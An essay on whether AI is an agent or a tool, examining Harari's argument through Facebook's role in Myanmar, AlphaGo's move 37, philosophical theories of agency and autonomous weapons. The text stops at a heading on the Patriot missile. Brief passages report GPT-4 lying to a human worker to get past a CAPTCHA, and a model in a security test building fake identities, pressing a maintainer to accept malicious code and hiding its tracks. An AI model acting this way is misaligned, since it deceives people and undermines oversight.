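# Is AI an agent or a tool? Harari's distinction and the ethics of delegating decisions to autonomous systems

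## Harari's claim that AI is an agent

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose term for computer systems that learn from data to recognise, predict, write and plan. Banks use such systems to score loan applicants, armies use them to propose targets, and carmakers use them to steer cars. Delegating a decision to a system means giving it the power to settle a matter within limits that somebody else has set. This raises the questions of whether the system really decides anything or only carries out what people decided earlier, and of who is responsible for the result. People often assume that answering one of these questions also answers the other.

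Yuval Noah Harari, an Israeli historian and the author of *Sapiens* and *Nexus*, makes the best-known argument that AI is an agent rather than a tool. He holds that AI differs in kind from knives, printing presses and atom bombs because it makes decisions by itself, whereas a tool's user decides how to use it. In *AI is not an agent*, written for the Oxford Internet Institute, Margaryan (2025) calls this distinction an erroneous but increasingly dominant way of thinking.

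### The claim from 2023 to 2026

In September 2023 Harari still called AI a tool. He told a London festival that it was "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself", as Taylor (2023) reported in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*. He contrasted it with the Hiroshima bomb, which a human being decided to drop.

A year later, when Harari published *Nexus*, a history of information networks, he no longer called AI a tool. In Gardels's interview *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, for the magazine Noema, he called AI an agent and every previous technology a tool. He argued that the inventor of a printing press decides what to print and the inventor of an atom bomb decides which cities to bomb, whereas an AI begins to make such choices itself. He had made almost the same comparison in 2023, so it is fair to ask how much the word "agent" adds to "a tool that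 makes decisions".

Harari's idea of an agent includes creativity. In his short essay *Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write a commentary on it, let alone a new holy book. In June 2025, in The Wall Street Journal's *'Sapiens' Author Yuval Noah Harari on the Promise and Peril of AI*, he called AI an agent because it can make decisions independently of people, invent new ideas, and learn and change by itself.

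Harari illustrated the claim with a knife at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, in a session called *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*. A person decides whether to use a knife to cut salad or to commit murder. Harari said that AI is a knife that can make that choice by itself, and can also invent new kinds of knives. He closed by asking the leaders in the hall whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons. In the discussion afterwards, he told a half-legendary story about fifth-century Britain, in which King Vortigern hires Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight the Picts and the Scots. The mercenaries win, notice that the country is rich and its people weak and divided, and take it for themselves. Harari said that rulers understand this danger with human mercenaries but do not see it with AI.

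Harari gave his clearest definitions in July 2026, in Jiménez Barca's *Yuval Noah Harari* (2026), an interview for the Spanish newspaper El País. He defined a tool as "something in your hands that you have full control over" and an agent as "an entity that makes decisions". On 5 October, in a London chapel, he again contrasted AI with the printing press and the atom bomb. According to The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he added that people are still in control and can stay in control if they make the right decisions, a condition his critics tend to leave out.

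### Two definitions and three powers

The two definitions rest on separate properties, control and decision-making, so something can fit both or neither. Control depends on how far people can foresee, steer and stop what a thing does, while deciding depends on whether the thing itself selects among options. A chainsaw that kicks back is not under anyone's full control, but it decides nothing. A chess program picks every one of its moves, but its owner can switch it off in the middle of the game. Harari's argument requires that whatever decides also escapes full control, and he relies on learning to connect the two.

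Harari explained the link with a coffee machine, in a stage interview with the journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin that The Singju Post transcribed. He said a machine that makes coffee at the press of a button is automatic but not an AI, because it does what people programmed it to do. If the machine has watched Sorkin for weeks, predicts that he would like an espresso, and has one ready, it is an AI. It is "really" an AI if it has also made him a drink it invented, which Harari named Bespresso.

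The example combines all three powers in one appliance, but real products can have one without the others. A bank can decide on loans for ten years with a scoring formula that never learns or changes. A phone keyboard learns its owner's vocabulary but makes no important decisions. An image generator produces a picture that nobody has drawn before, then sits idle until a person does something with it. Even a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, typically keeps the same internal parameters from the end of its training until its maker updates it, so "learns and changes by itself" describes its training better than its behavior in use.

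The difference matters because deciding, learning and inventing each affect responsibility differently. When a system decides, people no longer make the choice themselves. Learning makes the system's choices harder to predict, and invention can introduce options that nobody had thought to forbid. A scoring formula that only decides is easy to inspect, and its author can be asked to defend each line.

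Harari sometimes makes unpredictability part of the definition of AI. "If you can anticipate everything they will do, then it is not AI", he told Gardels. All AI is unpredictable by this definition, but someone would still have to examine the software a particular bank or army uses to find out whether it counts as AI.

### What "agent" can mean

The word "agent" has several established senses, and an argument can slide from one to another without anybody noticing.

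| Term | What it takes | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent (thin sense) | Takes in information, selects among actions, acts towards a goal | A robot vacuum cleaner picks a route around a chair |
| Intentional agent | Acts because of its own beliefs and desires, or states that play their role | A dog scratches at the door because it wants to go out |
| Moral agent | Can understand moral reasons and fairly receive blame or praise | An adult breaks a promise to a friend |
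| Legal agent | Has authority to act for someone else, called the principal | An estate agent signs a lease for the owner |
| Legal person | Can hold rights and duties in law | A bakery company owns its oven and owes its suppliers |
| AI agent | A product that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools | A program compares flights and books one |

Something can fit one row without fitting the others. The dog is an intentional agent but not a legal agent. The bakery is a legal person whether or not companies have minds. Vendors use the name "AI agent" for products usually built on language models, but the name doesn't show whether a product fits any of the other rows.

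Harari defines an agent as an entity that makes decisions. This requires agency only in the thin sense, with no claim about consciousness or morality. How much selecting counts as a "decision" is a separate question, for which the Go program AlphaGo became the standard test. The analogy with Vortigern's mercenaries requires intentional agency, because they were dangerous due to having interests of their own and acting on them. Harari partly recognizes the difference, since he also said at Davos that AI agents "can acquire the will to survive", but he gave no example in the speech of one that had. An AI can easily meet his definition without having interests of its own, so evidence that it makes decisions should not count as evidence for the analogy.

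### The argument step by step

Put together from these interviews and speeches, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. With every earlier technology, people decided how to use it.
2. AI systems make decisions, come up with new ideas, and learn and change without a person directing each step.
3. Anything with these powers is an agent, and nobody can foresee or fully control all that an agent will do.
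4. Whoever makes the decisions inside banks, courts, armies and media companies holds power in a modern society.
5. People are placing AI systems inside those institutions and letting them decide.
6. So power can pass from humans to machines.

GZERO Media's *Yuval Noah Harari* concludes that AI is the first technology that "can take power away from us". This does not depend on a robot revolt, and Harari told Gardels that the Terminator films mislead people. He offered the example of a brilliant tax lawyer, who is weaker than any lion in the savannah but stronger than all the world's lions inside the American legal system, because power there is exercised through documents. In a talk in Milan, published on 30 October 2026, he returned to the idea and called AI a native bureaucrat. A banker who cannot use an axe can still clear a forest by moving papers through the financial system.

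The argument then depends mostly on steps 4 and 5. *Bureaucracy is AI's habitat*, by the consultant Neely (2026), draws the natural conclusion that once an organisation connects a system's outputs to money and permissions, the system has institutional power, whatever anyone calls it. Neely finds Harari's wider forecasts more elegant than well supported, but thinks this narrow point holds without them. It does, but without step 3 a critic can say that power has only moved between people, from the loan officers to the executives who bought the software and set its thresholds. To show that power has moved to the machine, Harari has to show that the system decides something the executives did not decide and could not easily have foreseen.

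In October 2026 Harari argued for the same conclusion on the separate ground that no less intelligent being has ever controlled a more intelligent one. His example was that chickens do not control humans. Because this argument rests on intelligence, it would apply to a very intelligent system whether or not that system met the definition of an agent, but it has little bearing on the fairly simple systems that already sort loans and posts. Harari's evidence about those systems is historical and comes from Myanmar.

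### Facebook in Myanmar

In 2016 and 2017, Myanmar's army killed thousands of Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and drove hundreds of thousands more out of the country. Much of the propaganda against them ran on Facebook. Harari treats this as the first great harm done by machines that make decisions.

The system in question ranked posts. Such a system works in a loop. For each post it could show a user, it estimates how likely the user is to click, comment, share or stay. It adds up the estimates, using weights that engineers have chosen, and puts the posts with the highest totals at the top of the feed. Then it records what the user did and corrects its estimates. If furious posts hold people's attention longer, their scores rise and more people see them, even if no line of the code mentions hatred. The next round of ranking starts from those higher scores.

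Harari's account, in an interview transcribed by The Singju Post, follows this loop closely. Facebook gave its algorithms one goal, to increase user engagement, because its business depended on the time people spent on the platform. People in Myanmar were posting conspiracy theories about the Rohingya, but also cooking lessons and sermons on compassion. Harari says the algorithms experimented on millions of users, found that hate and fear kept them at the screen, and so "deliberately" started to spread hate-filled conspiracy theories, although nobody at Facebook wanted ethnic cleansing and most of the staff knew nothing about Myanmar.

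UN human rights experts concluded that Facebook had played a "determining role" in the genocide, and the company's own investigation also found fault with its practices and recommended a human rights strategy, according to Hendrix (2022), in *The Sunday Show*. Those findings concern the company and its platform rather than its algorithm, and a platform could play a determining role without ranking anything. Amnesty International went further and blamed the algorithm itself for spreading hatred of the Rohingya, according to Ortutay (2022), in *Amnesty report on Meta finds Facebook algorithm ‘proactively amplified and promoted’ anti-Rohingya*. More generally, models that maximise engagement also favour controversy, misinformation and extremism, according to a March 2021 article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Facebook's AI algorithms make misinformation, hate speech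 hard to uproot* (2021).

None of this shows how much the ranking added to what would have happened anyway. The conflict began before Facebook was widely used in Myanmar. An interviewee told PBS that violence in 2012 had already displaced about 140,000 Rohingya, when most people in the country had no phone. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part II* lists calls for annihilation in officers' speeches, in Buddhist temples, in YouTube videos and in anonymous Bluetooth messages that people received in cafés. Facebook was different because it was on every phone. Harari accepts a version of this. He says that the algorithms did not create the stories but picked which ones spread, and he calls them "kingmakers".

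On the evidence, the ranking system was an agent in the thin sense, because it took in information and selected posts in pursuit of a goal. The word "deliberately" implies more than that. The system needed to estimate what would hold attention, but it could have produced the same feed without representing the Rohingya, hatred, or harm. Nothing in the case shows that it wanted people to hate or knew what it was spreading.

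### The goal and the means

One objection is that people made the choices that mattered, including the choice of engagement as the goal and the choice of weights. They also had notice. Amnesty International points to evidence that the algorithms were amplifying advocacy of hatred as early as 2014, when riots in Mandalay led the authorities to block Facebook temporarily. Yet they spent little on prevention. The Ethics Centre's *Do algorithms spell doom for humanity* repeats a Guardian report that Facebook had only two Burmese-speaking content moderators around the time of the killings. Electe's *Harari Is Reading the Real Risk of AI Wrong*, apparently a company newsletter, argues that outrage was a means to revenue, that people set that goal in a meeting, and that calling the software an agent implicitly absolves them.

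Harari replies that the goal did not determine the means. Mark Zuckerberg and his colleagues asked for engagement, which cooking lessons can also produce. "Nobody instructed the AIs to spread hatred and outrage", he told Gardels. He makes the same argument about a pre-release test of the language model GPT-4. As Harari tells it, the model had to get past a puzzle designed to keep bots out, tried to hire a human online to solve it, and told the suspicious worker that it had a vision impairment. The testers had given it the goal, but he says nobody told it to lie.

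I think the reply is right about deciding, but it proves less about blame than either side supposes. Suppose a manager tells a salesman to double his sales, and the salesman starts lying to pensioners. The manager did not choose the lies, but if he learns of them and keeps both the target and the salesman, he has partly chosen the means as well. The same holds for Facebook. In the early years, its staff could say with some truth that they had not foreseen that hatred would drive engagement. The more they learned about this, the more their decision to keep the goal, the weights and the tiny moderation team became a decision about what the system would spread.

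Harari calls algorithms agents but still holds the company responsible for what they do. Monday Morning Memo's *How Facebook's Algorithms Fueled Anti-Muslim Hate in Myanmar* includes a passage of *Nexus* that criticizes Facebook's admission that it had not done enough to stop people from using the platform to incite violence. Harari objects that this admits only a failure to police users and ignores what the company's own algorithms did. Speaking to Sorkin, he compared the feed to the front page of The New York Times, where an editor who runs a conspiracy theory cannot excuse it by saying that somebody else wrote it. He said "it's on you" if your company's algorithms spread hate because that is its business model.

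### Blame, liability and accountability

"It's on you" can mean at least three things, and the Myanmar case pulls them apart.

A person is morally responsible for an outcome when it is fitting to blame or praise them for it. A father who forgets to collect his child from school because he was watching football deserves blame. Responsibility depends on what the person knew, could have known and could have done, which is why the dates of the warnings matter so much in judging Facebook's managers.

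Liability is a legal duty to compensate or to undergo punishment, and it can exist without moral fault. In many places, if a dog tears a postman's trousers, its owner must pay for them even if the owner took all reasonable care to secure the gate.

Accountability is a duty to explain and answer for a decision to someone who can impose consequences. A head teacher has to account for poor exam results to governors who can dismiss her, and she has to do so even if the results were not her fault and no one owes any money.

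UN investigators and Amnesty could publish findings about Facebook, but that did not give them the power to impose a penalty. The Rohingya refugees who sought reparations from the company raised a question of liability. Harari's own proposal also concerns liability. He wants the law to make social media companies liable for the actions of their algorithms but not for what their users write. A legislature could pass that rule without deciding whether a ranking system is an agent in any of the senses above, just as a court can order a dog's owner to pay damages without determining what the dog intended.

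## AlphaGo's move 37: what counts as making a decision

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the London company DeepMind, played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional who had won 18 world titles. AlphaGo won four games to one. More than 200 million people watched, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, each trying to surround more territory. The number of possible positions is about 1 followed by 170 zeros, so no computer can check them one by one.

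People mostly remember the match for move 37 of the second game. AlphaGo played a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally against an opposing stone to press it towards the edge of the board. Go players learn as children to do this on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects the memories of two DeepMind researchers. David Silver, who was in Seoul, recalls that players suspected the human operator of misplacing the stone. Marc Lanctot was watching in London, where a colleague narrating the game fell silent for a moment, and the room then spent an hour or two discussing what the program's plan could be. Lee took nearly fifteen minutes to answer the move (*Learning to Play*, 2026), and he lost the game.

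Nobody at DeepMind had picked move 37, and AlphaGo's developers could not at first explain it. If any machine has made a decision, AlphaGo seems to have made one here.

### How the program chose the move

AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search algorithm. A neural network is a large mathematical function. Training adjusts its internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs are good enough.

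The first is the policy network, which takes a board position and gives every legal move a probability. DeepMind first trained it to imitate strong human players, using games from an online Go server and adjusting the parameters so that the move the human had played received a high probability. On positions it had not seen before, its top-ranked move matched the human's 55.7% of the time, and its top five moves included the human's almost 90% of the time, according to *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017).

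Next, a copy of the policy network played against other versions of itself, and training adjusted its parameters to make the moves that had led to wins more likely. DeepMind then used this improved player to train the value network, which takes a position and returns a single number estimating who will win.

The parameters stayed fixed during a game. On each turn AlphaGo ran a tree search, which builds up a branching map of possible continuations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) lists its stages:

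1. Start from the current board and follow the most promising moves down the map.
2. On reaching the edge of the map, add a new position, with the policy network's probabilities for the moves that could follow.
3. Estimate who is winning there.
4. Carry the estimate back up and update the average result of every move along the path.

According to *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go* (2017), AlphaGo gave equal weight to two estimates in the third stage, one from the value network and one from a fast, crude playout to the end of the game. The program repeated the four stages many thousands of times and then played the move the search had tried most often.

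"Most promising" in the first stage has an exact meaning. The search follows the move with the highest score, where

score = Q + c × P × √T / (1 + N)

Q is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has tried it, T is the total number of times the search has tried any move from that position, and c is a constant set by the designers. The second half of the formula is a bonus for moves that seem likely but have seldom been tried. The bonus shrinks as N grows, so in the long run the search's choice depends mainly on Q.

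AlphaGo played move 37 despite calculating a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose it, according to a text on Google Arts & Culture. The figure is a neural network's estimate of how people play, not a count of real games or the chance that AlphaGo itself would play the move.

Suppose, for illustration, that c is 5 and the search's leading move has an average result of 0.1 and a bonus that has shrunk almost to zero. An untried move with a P of one in ten thousand has a score of 0.0005 × √T, which passes 0.1 only after about 40,000 tries of other moves. The search then tries it for the first time. If the resulting positions turn out badly, the move's average drops and the search goes back to the leading move. If they turn out better than the leading move's, the search keeps returning to the new move until it has the most visits.

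A match commentary quoted in *Learning to Play* is consistent with this account. AlphaGo had predicted a different continuation and found move 37 only after Lee played move 36. The part of the program that imitates people rated the move as extremely unlikely, but the part that looks ahead selected it anyway.

### What DeepMind decided and what AlphaGo decided

People chose the game, the training data, the constant c and the equal weights in advance. They also set AlphaGo's goal, to maximise the probability of winning, so a narrow win counted as much as a crushing one. A human operator put the stone on the board, but nobody chose the fifth line. If AlphaGo's estimates had been different on that turn, the stone would have gone somewhere else, but it would have made no difference if the engineers watching had changed their minds.

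In a modest but usable sense, a system decides when it has several options, its own evaluation determines which one it takes, and nobody has fixed the choice beforehand. AlphaGo decided on move 37 in this sense, as it did on its more ordinary moves.

Whether move 37 counts as a decision doesn't depend on how unlikely it was, though its fame can suggest otherwise. Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which helped him win, also had a one in ten thousand chance of being played, according to Google DeepMind. A program that placed stones at random would often play improbable moves without evaluating anything.

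Whether the move was creative is also a separate question. Lee said he had thought AlphaGo was merely a probability machine until he saw the move, which he called surely creative. But according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Player*, the algorithms contained no "genuinely novel insights or breakthroughs". DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis sets a higher standard for invention than Lee did, writing in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that true originality would mean inventing a game as deep as Go, not only a new strategy within it; AlphaGo could not even have proposed playing a different game.

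### Philosophers' tests for an agent

Philosophers disagree about how much more than this an agent needs. The oldest of the main accounts, known as the standard view, ties agency to intentional action. Elizabeth Anscombe argued in 1957 that an action is intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense that the agent answers by giving reasons. Donald Davidson added that a reason consists of a wish, or some other favourable attitude, and a belief about how to satisfy it, and that together these must cause the action as well as make sense of it. For example, a woman takes an umbrella because she wants to stay dry and believes it will rain. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, traces most later work on intention back to Anscombe and Davidson.

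AlphaGo has something that resembles Davidson's pair, because its goal of winning and its estimate that a stone on the fifth line serves that goal together caused the move. It is harder to say whether they amount to a desire and a belief. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung adopts a test for beliefs from other philosophers, which requires that the system's information be separate enough from its motives to combine with different goals, have some internal structure, and respond to new evidence. A human expert can use her knowledge of Go to let a child win narrowly without the child noticing. AlphaGo's value network represents a position only by how likely it is to lead to a win, and nobody could use it to let a child win in this way without further work.

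The tree search comes closer, because it tracks which position follows from each move separately from how much each position is worth. The philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks this is enough for acting for reasons, because systems that learn by reward and use such a model of their world act on facts that count in favour of their actions. Dung replies that this shows only a sophisticated way of pursuing goals. Acting for reasons in the full sense may also require the ability to examine one's reasons and endorse or reject them. AlphaGo could not do this, and when Lanctot's colleagues wanted to know why it had made the move, they had to work out an answer themselves.

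Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders deliberately defined agency without reference to the mind. Their three criteria, proposed in 2004, are interactivity (the agent and its environment act on each other), autonomy (the agent can change its state without a direct prompt from outside), and adaptability (the agent can change the rules by which it changes state). AlphaGo interacts with its opponent through the board, and its search changes the program's state thousands of times without a new move from the opponent. Adaptability is less clear, since AlphaGo changed its own rules during training but not during the match.

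Floridi holds that AI separates the ability to act from any need to "be intelligent, understand, reflect, consider or grasp anything". Van Lier quotes this passage and disagrees with it. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, which announces one of Floridi's lectures, describes AI as a radically new kind of agency without understanding or intention. On this view, AlphaGo could be an agent even though it did not know it was playing a game.

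Such permissive criteria can count too many things as agents. *From AI to Octopi and Back* points out that an octopus's tentacles meet all three of Floridi and Sanders's conditions. Few people would call a tentacle an agent in its own right, though, because it seems to be part of one. A defender of the tool view could similarly argue that AlphaGo is part of DeepMind rather than a separate agent.

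Christian List (2021) uses a definition of an intentional agent that can cover people, companies and machines. Such an agent has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on its surroundings on the basis of both. AlphaGo qualifies, though only within Go. List is a realist about companies, courts and states, meaning he thinks nobody can make sense of their behaviour without treating them as agents with goals. If that is the test, AlphaGo does well, because "It is trying to win" predicts its play better than anything a human observer could get from reading its parameters.

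### Agency by degrees

All of these accounts can be read as treating agency as a yes-or-no question, which some philosophers think is a mistake. Dung describes agency as a profile with five dimensions: pursuing goals, acting without outside prompting, affecting the world directly, planning, and acting for reasons. A pocket calculator has no goals, because it does not seek out or maintain any state. A chess program has goals in a minimal way. AlphaGo plans to some degree, because it looks ahead. A system can score high on one dimension and low on another, so it may make no sense to ask which of two systems is more of an agent overall.

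*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates AI agents from 0 to 5 on four dimensions and does not require them to have humanlike mental states. AlphaGo gets 3 for autonomy, 1 for its effect on the world, 2 for the complexity of its goals and 1 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model from Anthropic that was scored with access to software tools, also gets 3 for autonomy, but 3 for effect, 4 for goals and 3 for generality. AlphaGo was no less autonomous than the newer system, but it was harmless because it could affect only a Go board.

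*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) quotes a textbook definition by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in which an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own learning. This definition counts slightly against AlphaGo, which began by learning from human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random play. Silver told an interviewer that over 40 days it rediscovered the standard corner sequences that people had developed over thousands of years, then dropped some of them for better ones of its own.

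The systems sold as AI agents in 2026 do far more than play board games. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, reported on a cybersecurity test of Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic had not yet released. Fourie recounts that the model researched the people who maintained a piece of software, created several fake identities, tried to persuade one maintainer to approve malicious code and, when challenged, altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. This behaviour is hard to describe without referring to goals and plans, whether or not one thinks the model has beliefs.

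Enactivists, a last group of philosophers, would not be persuaded by any of this, because they ground agency in the way living things keep themselves alive. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply three conditions to language models: an agent must produce and maintain itself as a distinct individual, generate its own norms, and be the lasting source of its interaction with the world. They conclude that language models fail the first two conditions and partly fail the third, and that ChatGPT is better described as a "library-that-talks". AlphaGo plainly fails too, since losing to Lee would have had no consequences for it. A bacterium that swims away from a poison meets the conditions more easily, since it will die if it stays.

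So the disagreement is about whether an agent must have something at stake. If it must, playing better would not bring AlphaGo any closer to being an agent. Dung leaves this condition out for a practical reason. A definition that excludes artefacts from the start cannot be used to describe how AI systems differ, and those differences matter a lot to anyone who has to supervise them.

The table applies each account to four cases. The entries are inferences from the definitions, except for the ratings of AlphaGo's profile and the enactivist verdict on language models. Some philosophers would dispute these inferences.

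| | Standard view | Floridi and Sanders | List | Profile of degrees | Enactivists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No | No: it changes only when the room does | Barely: a reading, a set point and a switch | One minimal goal, no planning | No |
| AlphaGo | Disputed | Yes, if training counts | Yes, within Go | Fairly autonomous, very narrow, little effect | No: people supply the goal |
| AI agent of 2026 | Disputed | Mostly: how far it adapts in use varies | Yes | Broad, plans ahead, acts on real systems | No, for the language model inside |
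| Company | Disputed | Yes: it can rewrite its own rules | Yes | Broad, plans for years, large effect | Disputed: it sustains itself but is not alive |

The thermostat is a problem for Harari's claim that no earlier technology could make decisions. If reading a temperature and flicking a switch counts as a decision, the claim is false, because such devices existed long before AI. A stricter standard that requires full beliefs and the ability to reflect on reasons excludes the thermostat, but probably AlphaGo too. Harari needs a standard in between, such as learned evaluation combined with looking ahead. That standard is defensible, and AlphaGo meets it, but it marks a difference of degree, since there are many intermediate cases between automatic devices and systems like AlphaGo.

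### The case for calling AI a tool

Margaryan's reply to Harari starts from a more demanding definition of an agent, as something that acts with forethought and intention and can monitor and reflect on itself. She holds that machines cannot currently do this. She distinguishes three pictures of AI, as a competitor, a collaborator and a tool, and puts Harari's remark under the first. Her political worry about that picture is that it seems to transfer agency from people to machines. She cites the philosopher Thomas Fuchs's argument that the agency actually goes to the people who design and control the machines. She thinks calling AI a collaborator is no better, because it treats a person and an artefact as the same sort of thing.

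She also cites the philosophers Josiah Ober and John Tasioulas, who argue that developers should build AI systems as intelligent tools that help people flourish, not as proxies for human agency. Their advice seems to assume that developers could build AI systems that are more than tools.

Two older papers give reasons why a very capable machine could still be a tool. In *Computer Systems: Moral Entities but Not Moral Agents* (2006), Deborah Johnson argued that computer systems matter morally because designers and users build their intentions into them. In her view, a system is therefore never morally neutral, but it cannot be a moral agent because it has no intentions of its own. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), Joanna Bryson argued that people own robots and determine their goals, directly or indirectly, and should not describe robots as persons or hold them responsible for what they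 do. If designers could shift responsibility to their products, they would have a strong incentive to do so.

In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) takes the most uncompromising form of this position. He argues that people set an AI system's purposes from outside, and the system then behaves deterministically. A chatbot's answers vary because its developers built in randomness. When a system fails to serve its purpose, the manufacturer or operator adjusts it, as with any tool. Rehak accepts that such systems resemble large technical installations more than hammers, but he thinks talk of agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities that build, buy and use these systems.

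We may call something an "agent" only because we don't understand it. In *An Agent or a Tool?*, Holtgrave imagines a painter who buys a robot that paints on command. At first the results surprise her, but with practice she learns what to expect and how to phrase instructions. A bystander watching the robot says that it made the picture. The painter, who knows the robot as well as she knows her brushes, says that she did. Holtgrave thinks the painter is right, and that the bystander sees a second agent out of ignorance. Similarly, if somebody burns their hair with a toaster because they don't know how to use it, the toaster's agency is a bad explanation. Chance doesn't add another agent either, since an artist can throw dice on purpose.

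These arguments are strong objections to loose talk about AI. They fit most everyday uses of it, and they draw attention to who bought the system and for what purpose. Even Hassabis, whose company made AlphaGo, says the general AI it hopes to build could be "the ultimate tool" for science and medicine.

### Can a tool decide?

Harari's reply about Facebook, that a goal leaves the means open, also applies to the argument that AlphaGo made no decision because its purpose came from outside. DeepMind would have been content with any winning move. A newly hired chef also gets her purpose from outside and still decides what to cook, though the comparison is imperfect because she has purposes of her own and can resign.

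Determinism does not settle whether AlphaGo made a decision, because a fully determined procedure can still compare options and take the one it rates highest. Rehak also argues that AI systems have no internal representation of their situation. This is hard to accept for AlphaGo, because its search consists of representations of positions that have not yet occurred, and changing them changes the move.

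Holtgrave's painter is a tougher case. One could truthfully say that DeepMind beat Lee Sedol by means of AlphaGo, much as the painter paints by means of her robot. DeepMind's staff also had the practical knowledge Holtgrave asks for, since they knew roughly to expect strong moves. But Holtgrave's rule is that we should speak of a second agent only where it gives a better description, and here that depends on what we are describing. DeepMind is a fine answer to the question of who won. But an explanation of why the stone went on the fifth line has to cite AlphaGo's evaluations, because none of DeepMind's staff had a view on the matter. The engineers could not foresee the move even though they knew exactly how the search worked, because working out AlphaGo's moves in their heads would have required playing well enough to beat Lee themselves.

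Companies are also a difficult case for the tool view. Peter French argued in 1979 that a company's organisation chart and rules form an internal decision structure, which turns the acts of many individuals into a decision of the company. Manuel Velasquez objected that actions always originate in the members, and that a company has intentions only in an "as if" sense. Fourie sets out both sides. Velasquez's objection is very close to the argument that an AI's purposes come from people, so anyone who rejects it for companies needs a different argument against AI agency. One such argument is that a company contains people who understand what it is doing and can be called to account, while AlphaGo contains nobody. But that argument concerns moral agency and does not show that AlphaGo selected nothing.

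In the more recent *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Schmitz and Bryson (2025) call the choice between tool and moral subject a false dichotomy. They allow for "ordinary" agents, which are active entities without moral status. They also admit that the idea of AI as a tool is under strain, because a traditional tool serves a definite purpose, whereas a few large providers now sell systems for almost any purpose and market them as agents. But they still insist on human accountability. When responsibility disappears into a system, creating what they call an ethics sink, they blame the people who designed the institution and its technology that way. Part of their reasoning is that accountability works through penalties. Officials care about their careers and freedom, so the threat of losing them can deter them from misconduct.

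Bryson can therefore defend everything she wanted from the tool view without denying that software decides things. She only has to abandon the word "tool", or at least broaden its meaning.

### From deciding to blame

AlphaGo selected every one of its moves in the fourth game, which it lost. Scolding it for carelessness after Lee's move 78 would still have been absurd, because it could not understand a reproach or care about losing. DeepMind could look for the weakness and train a better version, but that would be repairing the program rather than blaming it, since blame requires a moral agent. Dung, who readily attributes agency to artificial systems, sets aside the question of moral agency because acting on moral reasons is a special kind of agency that most agents do not need.

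Calling a system an agent because it makes decisions is easy to defend in the thin sense of the word, but only moral agents are responsible for what they decide. Without showing that the system is a moral agent, people can wrongly conclude that it is responsible for the outcome, or at least that its owner is less responsible. Harari does not draw this conclusion himself, since he wants companies to be liable for their algorithms, but his use of "agent" makes it easy for others to draw.

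Harari's critics can make the opposite mistake. They are correct that AI systems lack intention and self-reflection, but they may conclude from this that people still make all the decisions. Margaryan and Harari define "agent" differently, and each could be right about AlphaGo. It makes decisions, which fits Harari's definition, but it lacks the forethought Margaryan's requires, that of a mind that considers its own future.

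Coding agents show more clearly than Go how the word "decision" can hide whether anyone made a deliberate choice. *(No) Separation of Concerns* (Cheong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes what happens when a company asks a coding agent, a program that writes software by itself, to add a feature. The agent also settles how long the feature will store people's data, whether personal details end up in the logs, and whether blind users can operate the new screen with a screen reader. A developer then approves all of it, possibly without anyone having made these choices deliberately. It would be false to say that the developer decided on the storage period or that the coding agent is to blame for it. But a customer who asks why the company has kept her address for ten years still needs an answer from someone who works there.

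## Patriot missiles, landmines and drones: weapons that select targets

Harari often contrasts AI with the atom bomb, which cannot choose a city to destroy. The landmine is a harder case for him. Somebody decides where to bury a mine, but nobody decides whom it will kill or when. It might kill a soldier the next morning or a farmer thirty years later. Harari told El País that a tool is something in a person's hands and under their full control, and a buried mine hardly fits that definition.

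James Vincent pointed out in a 2021 article for The Verge that a landmine is a "killer robot" if the term means any machine that targets combatants without human oversight. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a case study for lawyers, reprints the article along with a more careful statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). An autonomous weapon is roughly one that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention, though governments are still negotiating the wording in Geneva. According to the ICRC, something in the weapon's surroundings triggers it by matching a "target profile", a general approximation of a type of target. The user does not choose the specific target, or the precise time or place of the strike.

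A mine has a crude target profile. The fuse of an anti-tank mine typically needs a much heavier load than a person on foot to set it off, so the designer chooses vehicles as the type of target by choosing the fuse, but a tractor fits that profile as well as a tank does.

This is still not much of a selection. Unlike AlphaGo, a mine does not compare options. It reacts to whoever steps on it, and its designer can state in advance how it will respond to every possible load. So neither a human nor a machine picked the victim. Harari's argument hardly allows for this possibility, because he quickly concludes that the machine has started choosing once people have stopped.

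The Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the 1980s, flies to an area, circles for up to nine hours and dives on any air-defence radar whose emissions it detects. Such weapons are called loitering munitions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Harpy with three American defensive systems, Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, as weapons that have for decades been able to select and engage targets under defined conditions. Several official inquiries examined what went wrong with the Patriot in Iraq in 2003.

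### How the Patriot works

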